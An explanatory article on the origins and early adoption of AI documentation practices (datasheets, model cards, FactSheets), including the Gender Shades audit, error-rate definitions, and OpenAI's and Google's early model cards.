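# Model cards and system cards, from research proposal to industry practice

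## Why AI models are documented, and how practices spread

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model to describe its intended use, test results and limits. A datasheet records why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. Researchers proposed these short standard documents in 2018 and 2019. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now publish a longer document developed from them, called a system card, with most major releases. Some system cards contain hundreds of pages on safety testing.

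### Models, systems and tests

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs examples through the function, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the function gives useful outputs for inputs that were not in the training examples. A small image classifier may have a few million weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can reliably find a model's faults by inspecting them.

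A model's training examples come from a dataset, such as a collection of labelled photographs or a large body of text from the web. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) write in *Datasheets for Datasets* that a model is unlikely to work well in a setting that differs from its training or test data. The risk of a mismatch grows when the people building a product are expert in neither machine learning nor the field where the product will be used.

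Developers look for faults by running evaluations, which are tests with a fixed set of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. An overall score can hide large differences in performance. If a face-analysis model errs on 1 percent of 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and on 33 percent of 100 photographs of darker-skinned people, it makes 42 mistakes in 1,000 attempts. Its developer can then truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.8 percent. Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each relevant group or condition, would reveal the gap.

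It also matters what the developer tested. Most people use a model only as part of a system, which combines the weights with filters that block certain requests or answers, standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, tools such as web search, and rules on who may have access. A tester who queries a language model's weights directly might get directions for making a poison, while a chatbot built on the same weights refuses because a filter catches the request. Both results are correct, but the first applies to the model and the second to the system. Tools can also make a system more dangerous than the model alone, for example by letting it send payments. An operator can change a system by editing the instructions, without changing the weights, and earlier test results may then no longer hold. If a developer offers the weights for download, whoever runs them decides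 which safeguards to keep.

### The information problem

A developer knows what data went into a model, what the training rewarded and which tests went badly, but the hospital that buys the model does not. Nor does the job applicant whose application it ranks, or the regulator who receives the applicant's complaint. Economists call this an asymmetry of information. As a result, according to Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, people who wanted to use a trained model had no way of understanding its systematic effects before they deployed it.

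Face analysis is the standard example of why models need documentation. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later tested three commercial gender classifiers, which were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33 percent on darker-skinned women. An outsider had to build the test, when the products were already on sale, because whatever documentation came with such models contained very little about their performance or pitfalls.

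People who lack information about a model need it for different reasons. A software company wants to know whether the model suits its product and what extra checks to build around it. A policymaker wants to know how the system could fail in ways that affect the public. Someone the model has harmed may want grounds for a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues included such people among the intended readers of model cards. They are in the weakest position, because they never chose the product and have no contract with anyone who did.

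The developer may also lack the information that users need. If nobody measured a classifier's errors on darker-skinned women, the developer had no figure to withhold. Documentation should therefore pass on what the developer already knows and make the developer find out what they don't. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to do both, asking creators to reflect on how they made a dataset and to inform the people who would use it.

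Mitchell and colleagues expected some developers to document their models voluntarily, since better-informed customers can pick the model that suits them, and a developer with a good model gains from the comparison. The argument is weaker for a developer whose model performs badly for some group, who gains by not reporting this unless buyers treat the omission as a bad sign. Governments have addressed the same problem in other industries by making disclosure compulsory. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel cite rules that required firms to reveal their use of toxic chemicals, food manufacturers to print nutritional information and restaurants to show their hygiene scores. They noted that most studies of such rules had looked at average effects across all the firms affected, at the design of the programme or at a firm's surroundings, and had paid less attention to differences among the organisations themselves.

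### The datasheet in electronics

The proposals followed the example of the electronics industry, where documents of this kind work well. An engineer choosing a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, reads its datasheet for the capacitance, the tolerance around that figure, the highest safe voltage and the working temperature range. Real capacitors, unlike the idealised device in textbooks, leak charge and have some internal resistance. Leakage can ruin a timing circuit that has to hold its charge, while resistance matters more in a power supply. Small deviations like these look trivial in a part on its own but can have serious consequences in the finished machine, and Gebru and colleagues saw the same risk in datasets.

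Much of the datasheet's value comes from standards and testing outside the document. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, publishes standards for manufacturing conditions, operating characteristics and tests. Because manufacturers measure in the same way, an engineer can compare the figures for two rival parts. The engineer can also check those figures with a sample and a bench meter.

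Contracts and liability law can make the figures in a datasheet enforceable. A purchase order can incorporate the datasheet's limits, so that the buyer may reject a batch that falls outside them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of sales law that American states have adopted, a seller's description of goods creates an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. Manufacturers therefore commonly separate the minimum and maximum values they guarantee from the "typical" values they do not.

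In 2018, machine learning had no standard stress tests for models and no standard format for reporting results, as Mitchell and colleagues observed. Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet was not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contained. The analogy with electronic components is also strained because a capacitor's maker can list the conditions that matter for the one thing it does, while the developer of a general-purpose language model has to choose a few of its many uses to test.

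### How practices spread and change

Sociologists and communication scholars have spent decades studying how new practices spread, and some of their terms closely fit the history of model documentation. The best-known framework comes from Everett Rogers, who drew together hundreds of studies. As AURA Lab's *Diffusion of Innovations* explains, Rogers defines an innovation as any idea, practice or object that people perceive as new, so a datasheet in 2018 was routine to an electrical engineer but an innovation to a machine-learning researcher. An adopter is a person or organisation that takes up the innovation. In Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's classic 1943 study of how hybrid seed corn spread among farmers, the seed was the innovation and each farmer who decided to plant it was an adopter.

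Practices change more than corn seed does as they spread from one user to the next. Rogers defined re-invention as the degree to which a user changes an innovation while adopting and implementing it. Rice and Rogers (1980), in *Re-invention in the innovation process*, developed the idea using Dial-A-Ride, a flexible small-bus service that feeds regular bus routes. A town that adopted Dial-A-Ride but ran the buses only for elderly residents would have re-invented it. Rice and Rogers classified the influences on re-invention by whether the change was intentional and where it came from, giving four combinations.

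Re-invention is a neutral term. One way to measure it is to count the elements of an implementation that differ from the innovation's core elements, the features that researchers hold responsible for its effectiveness. Adopters can change many other features without making the innovation less effective, but dropping one core element can defeat its purpose. Changes tend to accumulate because people adapt a technology to their own needs. According to UW–Madison Extension, an innovation may therefore change in nature between its early adopters and the majority of its users.

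Decoupling means adopting the visible form of a practice while the work behind it stays unchanged. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, who tried to explain why organisations kept adding departments, programmes and procedures that research repeatedly found were only loosely connected to daily work. They argued that organisations gain legitimacy, and with it resources, by having the structures that society regards as proper, whether or not the structures improve results. The rules behind these structures are general, so following them closely causes trouble in particular cases, and inspecting the work closely would record the mismatch between rules and practice. Managers therefore keep the structure, let professionals get on with the job, and evaluate them lightly. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count patients treated and try to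 ignore information on cure rates.

This need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought people's confidence in such arrangements was in no way fraudulent, and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. They thought decoupling was less likely where outsiders can easily judge the output, because customers inspect it and survival depends on efficiency. Cars are fairly easy to judge because a buyer can examine each one, while schools are harder to judge because it is difficult to establish what a graduate has learned. Capacitors are clearly closer to cars. AI models fall somewhere between cars and schools, since anyone can try one out, but testing it for rare or dangerous failures takes skill, money and often access that only the developer can give.

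In a 1983 article on why organisations adopt practices, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why those in the same line of work grow so alike. They attributed this to three pressures, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure comes from the law, the state or others on whom an organisation depends. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the case of WNET, a New York public television station partly funded by the government. When the Reagan administration cut that funding, the station came under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.

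Imitative (mimetic) pressure arises from uncertainty. An organisation that cannot tell what will work copies one that seems to be succeeding. According to *The Emulation of Western Organizational Patterns in Meiji Japan*, states that industrialised late followed the organisational patterns of the first industrial countries and adapted them to their own societies. Adopters can thus re-invent a practice while copying it.

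Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared training and standards from one employer to the next. Meyer and Rowan give the example of personnel departments, which appeared in all sorts of organisations after psychologists developed a theory of personnel selection and began to certify specialists in it.

Powell (2023), who co-authored the theory, described its limits in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture that reused the article's title. Fierce competition on performance can make organisations alike without any of the three pressures. Where competition is weaker, organisations may converge if they belong to a well-structured field and also face common regulation, cannot predict what brings success, or employ people with an active professional project. Powell also listed objections he would raise if he were reviewing the article today, including that it did not explain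 what happens when the pressures work against one another. The pressures are hard to separate in practice. WNET was subject to all three, and when a company publishes a document shortly before a law requires it, one cannot tell from the date alone whether the company was obeying the law, copying a rival or following the advice of its own researchers.

The spread of a practice also does not guarantee that organisations become alike. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, treats similarity among organisations as a possible outcome of diffusion, and notes that many researchers had wrongly treated it as the cause. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to have similar formal structures but still differ widely in what they did. The number of companies that publish model cards is therefore evidence about formal structure, but poor evidence about the testing those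 companies do.

### Form and substance

A company adopts the form of model documentation when it publishes the document, and the substance when it does the testing and disclosure that the document was designed to bring about. A company that fills in every heading of a model card without testing its model on different groups has adopted only the form, which is an example of decoupling. One that drops the headings and the name but runs those tests and publishes the results has re-invented the form and kept the substance. One that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results has done half of what was proposed.

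Outsiders can see a document's form at once and judge its disclosures by reading them, but they mostly depend on the developer's account of the testing unless they have enough access to repeat it. It also matters when the document was written, which may not be clear from the finished version. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and opposed automating the answers, so that people could notice problems and still change their plans. A team that fills in the same answers after release may produce a similar-looking datasheet, but others are already using the data by then.

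## The 2018–2019 proposals to document datasets and models

Between March 2018 and January 2019, researchers proposed five kinds of document for datasets, models and AI services. Several of the proposals cited as evidence Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial gender classifiers. Gebru later co-wrote two of the five.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer vision company based in China, sold them as online services that programmers could build into their own software. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6 percent and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.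 A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three palest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
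| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A vendor that published only the bottom row could have claimed an accuracy between 87.9 and 93.7 percent. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have shown that Face++ misclassified 16.5 percent of darker-skinned people, but not that almost all of those errors were on women. To find this out, a tester has to split the results by skin type and gender together, a practice known as intersectional evaluation. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the test set but accounted for at least 61 percent of each product's errors.

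Poorer photographs might have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the portraits of the South African members, which had consistent pose and lighting and included people with both lighter and darker skin. In this group, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. The researchers were more cautious about the cause, since darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Their figures apply only to guessing gender from posed portraits, not to face recognition, the task of identifying a particular person.

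Customers could not have learned any of this from the vendors' documentation. None of the three companies reported results on existing gender benchmarks or described its training data. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Customers also could not find out whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to publish the demographic make-up of their training and test data and to report performance for each subgroup. Datasheets soon addressed the first request, and model cards addressed the second.

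### Datasheets for Datasets

Gebru and colleagues posted their first draft on 23 March 2018, a month after the audit appeared. They proposed that datasets, pretrained models and commercial online services each come with a document of three to five pages, modelled on the electronics industry's datasheets. They later narrowed the proposal to datasets. The final version, published in December 2021, lists 57 questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. Seven of the questions invite further comments.

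The dataset's creator first explains why the dataset was made, who made it and who paid for it. The largest group of questions, with 16, covers composition. The creator states what each item represents, how many there are and whether they are a sample of something larger. Other questions cover missing values, known errors and links to outside material that may disappear. If the data relate to people, the creator also reports which subpopulations the dataset identifies and in what proportions, whether anyone could identify an individual, and whether the data reveal sensitive facts such as health or religion. Gebru and colleagues recommended reading "relates to people" broadly to include any text a person has written.

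The collection questions cover how the data were gathered, what the workers who gathered them were paid, and whether the people concerned knew, consented and could withdraw their consent. The preprocessing questions cover cleaning and labelling, and whether the raw data still exist. Users need this information because some steps are irreversible. If the creator has turned each text into a "bag of words", which keeps the words but not their order, nobody can use the result to study word order. The questions on uses cover tasks people have already tried with the dataset, others it might suit, and those for which nobody should use it. The distribution questions cover licences, fees and export controls, and the maintenance questions cover contact details, corrections and what happens to old versions.

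The questions changed considerably during about two years of trials. The researchers wrote example datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and found gaps and repetitions in the questions. They then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. After watching the teams work, they reworded the questions to discourage bare yes-or-no answers. Teams tended to avoid the questions grouped under "Legal and Ethical Considerations", so the researchers dropped that section and spread its questions among the others, where teams were more likely to answer them. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts that bear on compliance.

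Gebru and colleagues did not report how many answers they received before and after these changes, so the size of the effect is unknown. The trials suggest that a company's willingness to disclose information depends partly on how the question is worded and how its lawyers view the answer. The researchers acknowledged that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk, for instance by revealing proprietary information. They also expected dataset creators to adapt the questions to their own workflows, and saw this need as the main obstacle to wider use.

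### Data statements, nutrition labels and FactSheets

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a document specifically for collections of speech and writing, whereas a datasheet's questions have to suit other kinds of data too, such as photographs and bank records. A data statement covers factors that linguists know affect language, such as dialect, the setting in which people spoke or wrote, and their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. It gives similar details about the people who labelled the data, because their backgrounds influence how they read a text. Bender and Friedman wanted a full statement with every new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in each paper that used the dataset. They estimated that writing the full statement would take no more than two to three hours once the information was available.

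"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" (2018) includes an example describing about 19,000 tweets collected and labelled for hate-speech research. About 23 percent of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television programme. The annotators were 16 people recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism and 1,065 crowdworkers. The researchers knew only the crowdworkers' country of residence. These details matter to anyone planning to train a general hate-speech filter on the labels.

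Bender and Friedman also imagined a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American system for detecting disease outbreaks from tweets. The system fails because one component, which picks out tweets written in English, was trained on edited American and British text and rejects most of the local English tweets. Nobody at the hospital knows this, and the American developers discover the cause only after a long investigation. A data statement for that component would have let the hospital's staff see the mismatch before installing the system.

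In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues used much more automation than Gebru and colleagues thought wise. Their label has up to seven modules, and only the basic description of the file is required. People write the modules on the dataset's origin and the meaning of each column. Software can generate others, such as summary statistics and plots of pairs of variables, and can help to compare the data with an outside source such as the census. The team limited its work to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. Its prototype described Dollars for Docs, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica on companies' payments to doctors.

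The Dataset Nutrition Label was meant to help data specialists judge a dataset's quality quickly. Holland and colleagues had some evidence that these readers lacked guidance, since 74 percent of respondents to their online survey worked in organisations with no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. Automation reduces the work of producing a label, but it also reduces the reflection that datasheets were meant to prompt.

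IBM's proposal, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), had the widest scope because it asked suppliers to document a whole AI service. A speech translation service, for example, may combine separate models for recognising speech, translating it and speaking the result, but the customer deals only with the finished product. Arnold and colleagues noted that a system built from safe components can be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared the formats and observed that programmers who build on such a service are unlikely to handle its models or datasets directly.

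The FactSheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. It covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data, models and versions). Suppliers could add test results later but never delete any. Arnold and colleagues expected FactSheets to start out voluntary and then spread through peer pressure and customer demand, as the Energy Star efficiency label had for household appliances. They thought independent certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses.

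The FactSheets paper also identified a weakness in all documents of this kind. A supplier who picks the metrics and test conditions may pick those that "present the service in a favorable light". The paper proposed standard tests, defined precisely enough for customers to repeat them, but nobody had yet written such standards.

### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues, a team of eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto, presented model cards at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They wanted each card to be one to two pages long. Its central feature was disaggregated evaluation, which developers would report along with what the model was for. The team suggested nine sections, which developers could adapt to the model and its likely readers.

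A model card begins with **model details**, which cover who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and an address for questions. Readers can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest, the date to infer which techniques and data were available, and the version number to match a known bug to the right release. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques in this section.

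In the **intended use** section, the developer lists the tasks and users it had in mind and the uses that are out of scope. A botanist in Kenya, for example, needs to know whether a plant-recognition model covers the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. The idea of listing unsuitable uses came from warning labels on food and toys and from disclaimers in electronics datasheets. The developer might advise against using a language model on very short texts, or suggest a different model that better suits the reader's purpose.

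**Factors** may change how well the model works. They include the groups people belong to, instruments such as cameras or microphones that capture the input, and surrounding conditions such as dim light or humid air. The developer lists the factors likely to matter and the ones tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. This exposes missing tests. A developer who knows that skin type affects face detection, but has no test photographs labelled by skin type, should put both facts on the card.

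Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test combinations of groups as well as single ones. They based this on the work of Kimberlé Crenshaw, who pioneered the study of intersectionality in critical race theory. Crenshaw had written about Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women could not get hired. Separate figures for women and for Black employees would not have revealed this. Medicine offered a precedent for reporting results by group, since the US Food and Drug Administration had required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

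In the **metrics** section, the developer explains which performance measures it reports and why, how uncertain they are, and where it set the decision threshold. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, and people may disagree about whether missed cases or false alarms are worse. The operator of a surveillance system wants to miss nobody, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommended that developers list every type of error and explain which ones they tried hardest to reduce.

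The section on **evaluation data** identifies the test datasets and explains why the developer chose them and how it prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted these datasets to be public, so that outsiders could repeat the tests, and to contain difficult cases as well as typical ones. For example, a company that builds a model for one workplace might test it on people who resemble the staff and also on children, older people and others who seldom go there. Ideally, the developer describes the **training data** just as fully. If the data are proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, the developer should at least describe how groups are distributed in them, to help readers anticipate the model's biases.

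**Quantitative analyses** contain the test results. The developer reports how the model performed for each factor separately, such as for men and for women, and then for combinations of factors, such as for older men, with confidence intervals where possible.

In the **ethical considerations** section, the developer discusses whether the model uses sensitive data, whether anyone might use it for decisions about health or safety, whom it could harm and how badly, and what the developer did to reduce the risk. Developers who cannot determine the risks should record that they considered them and the risks remain unknown. Mitchell and colleagues thought this deliberation worthwhile even when it produced no precise solution. The **caveats and recommendations** section covers remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data, further tests the results suggest, and what an ideal test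 dataset would contain.

### Four error rates

The figures in a model card depend on what the developer divides by what. A smile detector can make a false positive, when it labels a face as smiling that is not, or a false negative, when it misses a smile. Four rates follow from these two mistakes:

- The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of faces that are not smiling.
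- The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of faces that are smiling.
- The false discovery rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of faces that the detector labels as smiling.
- The false omission rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of faces that the detector labels as not smiling.

In an invented example, a developer tests a smile detector on 900 younger people and 100 older men.

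| | 900 younger faces | 100 older men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 423 | 27 |
| False negatives | 27 | 3 |
| False positives | 18 | 9 |
| True negatives | 432 | 61 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| False discovery rate | 4.1% | 25.0% |
| False omission rate | 5.9% | 4.7% |

The detector classifies 943 of the 1,000 faces correctly, an overall accuracy of 94.3 percent. Among the younger faces, it labels 441 as smiling, and 18 of those labels are wrong, a false discovery rate of 4.1 percent. Among the older men, it labels 36 as smiling, and 9 of those labels are wrong. That is a rate of 25 percent, so a quarter of the older men in an automatic album of smiling photographs would not be smiling.

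However, the detector does slightly better on the older men by the false omission rate, so a developer who wanted a flattering card could publish only that rate. The older men's rate is lower because only 30 of the 100 were smiling, compared with half of the younger people, and the false discovery and false omission rates both depend on how common smiles are. If the detector had missed 6 percent of the older men's smiles and raised a false alarm on 4 percent of their other faces, as it did for the younger group, its false discovery rate for older men would still have been 9 percent. The rest of the rise to 25 percent comes from worse performance on older men.

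Some of these comparisons correspond to formal definitions of fairness. A model satisfies equality of opportunity if its false negative rate is the same for every group, and equality of odds if its false positive rate is also the same. The invented detector satisfies neither definition because its false negative rate differs between groups.

Results for small groups are also less certain. Only 36 older men were labelled as smiling, so the 95 percent confidence interval for their false discovery rate runs from about 14 to 41 percent, compared with about 3 to 6 percent for the younger faces. Splitting the older men by skin type or lighting would leave only a few faces in each subgroup. A developer who wants useful intersectional results therefore has to collect extra test data from small groups.

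Even specialists can mix these terms up. Buolamwini and Gebru defined their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value. That quantity is the false discovery rate, but their subgroup figures add up to their totals only if the error rate means the share of each group's faces that a product misclassified.

### The two example cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format worked. One was for a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had trained in 2018 on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The card listed uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding smiling photographs and describing images to blind people. It excluded detecting emotions, because the people who labelled CelebA had judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling.

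The card lists all four error rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals and a threshold of 0.5. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so the detector often labelled them as smiling when they were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might be unsuitable for a diverse audience, and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

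The card also shows how much disaggregated evaluation depends on the available labels. The team named race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that might matter, but tested only gender and age because CelebA had labels for those. The labels were binary, and annotators had assigned them by appearance. The results therefore omitted skin type, which Gender Shades had just shown to be important in commercial face analysis. The card listed this omission under caveats and described the test dataset that would fill the gap, so readers could learn that skin type was untested, which customers of the three commercial gender classifiers could not.

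The card's written descriptions of two error rates are reversed. It describes the false discovery rate as a share of the "not smiling" predictions and the false omission rate as a share of the "smiling" ones. The paper's discussion of older men uses the false discovery rate correctly.

The other card describes the toxicity classifier in Perspective, a product already in wide use. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company, Alphabet, had launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. The classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. A news report in the AI Incident Database found that an early version rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87 percent toxic, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model had done well on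 Jigsaw's test data, and Jigsaw had also audited the labels that human raters gave to the training comments. After users complained, a second audit found that most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were toxic. In *Fairness matters*, Google accepted that the model might misread positive uses of words such as "gay" and "transgender".

For the card, Mitchell and colleagues compared version 1 of the classifier with version 5, the latest at the time. They tested both on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates, so that each term appeared in both toxic and harmless sentences. Real comments would have been a poor test because those that mention frequently attacked groups are disproportionately abusive.

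The card reports pinned AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC is calculated on sentences about one group mixed with sentences from the whole test set. If the classifier gives harmless sentences about lesbians higher scores than toxic sentences about other people, the figure for "lesbian" falls. Version 1 scored low on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". By version 5, after Jigsaw had worked to reduce the bias, performance was more equal across the terms.

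Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that developers should update the card with each release, and that teams might find such biases earlier if every launch included a card. The second point was reasonable, but the Perspective case does not demonstrate it, because users had found the problem and Jigsaw had reduced it before the card recorded the improvement. The test was also narrow. Its artificial sentences covered a small set of very specific comments, a limitation noted in the card.

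Fortune (2019) reported that when Jigsaw was asked about racial bias in Perspective, it pointed to a technique for reducing bias that involved model cards. Publishing a card does not change the model, though the testing behind the card may lead a developer to change it. The published test varied only the identity terms in a sentence, so it could not have revealed a bias against the way some people write.

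### Limits that the researchers conceded

Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits of releasing the model outweighed the foreseeable risks. They gave no rules for conducting that review.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" allows for developers keeping their training data private. Its example card for Perspective's toxicity classifier describes the training data as proprietary. The card names Wikipedia and *The New York Times* among the sources of comments and explains that crowdworkers labelled the comments, but it gives no breakdown by group, which the paper had recommended as the minimum. That breakdown would have been useful because the make-up of the training comments had caused the classifier's bias.

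Testing by group was difficult. Suitable test datasets were still rare in 2019, and Mitchell and colleagues were unsure how, or even whether, to label people by race and gender, which are sensitive categories. They preferred labels people had chosen for themselves, or else a clear note that the labels recorded how others perceived those people. Gebru and colleagues faced the same problem with datasheets, because a dataset's creator often needs demographic labels to find a bias but may be unable to obtain them without intruding on people's privacy.

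The most serious limit was that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's integrity. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could, at least in the near term, standardise cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether deliberate or accidental. They also left the study of how different readers would interpret a card for future work.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" therefore described model cards as one tool among many. It also called for outside organisations to audit models, for technical and non-technical analysts to try to make them fail ("adversarial testing"), and for a wider range of users to be able to report problems.

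## Early adoption from 2019 to 2022, and what the cards contained

Google, where most of the format's inventors worked, and OpenAI were among the first companies to publish model cards, each for a small number of models. The format reached tens of thousands of models through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share trained models.

### OpenAI's cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It held back the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and released four versions of increasing size by November. While only the smallest was public, Jeff Wu added warnings to the project's README, the file that visitors to a software repository see first, in *update readme with usage caveats and calls for research*. Wu cautioned that nobody understood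 the model's worst behaviour well, that its training text contained biases and factual errors, and that people should label its output as synthetic before spreading it widely. Wu said the warnings were loosely inspired by Mitchell and colleagues' paper, and thought such sections could be good practice for any open-source research with broad applications.

OpenAI had given GPT-2 a separate card by August 2019, three months before Google opened its own card site. It updated the card when it released the full version of the model on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) ruled out any use that required the generated text to be true, because the model did not distinguish fact from fiction. Hugging Face later quoted the card's lists of users and uses. OpenAI expected researchers to be the main users,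 and thought others would probably use GPT-2 for writing help, fiction and poetry, games, and chatbots. But it advised against putting the model into systems that interact with people unless the operator first studied the relevant biases.

The card contained much less about test results. OpenAI had probed GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias, but described these probes as not comprehensive. In the November update it reported no statistically significant difference in bias between the two largest versions, but this did not show how biased either one was. A text generator, unlike a smile detector, has no single kind of error to count. OpenAI admitted that it was hard to know which disciplined tests would suit a model with such a wide range of outputs, and asked outside researchers to investigate and share their results. It kept the parts of the format on intended use and added material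 on misuse, including the roughly 95 percent accuracy of its program for detecting GPT-2's writing.

OpenAI published a card for the next model, GPT-3, in September 2020. This time it kept the weights private and let customers use the model through an online service. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models*, compared the company's documents from 2018 to 2023. They found that the GPT-3 card extended the intended uses to commercial products but defined prohibited uses only vaguely, as those that "cause societal harms".

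The GPT-3 card also described how OpenAI would review customers' applications in several steps, from their first access to the service through to continued monitoring for policy violations. No card for a downloadable model could describe such a process, because it was part of the system rather than the model. OpenAI later changed it. In October 2022 the company stopped requiring customers to get approval before launching an application, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register one. These changes made the 2020 description out of date.

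### Google's card site and toolkit

Google opened its model card site on 21 November 2019. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) introduced the first two cards, which covered the face detection and object detection features of an image-analysis service for programmers.

Google's *Face Detection* describes a model that finds faces in a picture and marks features such as eyes and noses, without identifying anyone. Google listed conditions in which the model might miss a face, including poor light, blur, a head turned more than 90 degrees to the side, and pupils fewer than 10 pixels apart. It tested the model on three research datasets separate from the training data and reported recall, the share of faces that the model finds, for groups based on factors including perceived skin tone, age, and gender presentation. The 2019 smile-detector card had listed skin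 tone as untested. The gaps in recall between groups were all below 3 percent. Readers could download the raw results and try the model on their own pictures.

The card still left Google to judge which results to show and how to describe them. Google showed results only for categories with more than 400 examples in the test data. This rule keeps out unreliable figures, but it can also exclude the small combined groups in which an audit like Gender Shades finds the largest errors. Google called the demographic gaps "relatively small", while in one set of results it said recall varied "significantly" between face sizes, although the figures ranged only from 0.91 to 0.94. It may have meant statistical significance, but a hurried reader would probably conclude that face size mattered much more than skin tone.

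Fang and Miao (2020) wrote in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* that cards of this quality took substantial time and effort and often required a detailed evaluation of both the data and the model. Their toolkit, which Google released for free in July 2020, reduced the clerical part of this work. It began with a schema, a fixed list of named fields that software can read. If a developer had trained a model with TensorFlow Extended, Google's software for managing the steps of training, the toolkit filled in some fields from that software's records, such as performance statistics and the number of examples in each class. The developer then chose which figures and graphs to show, and wrote the sections on intended uses, limitations and ethics by hand.

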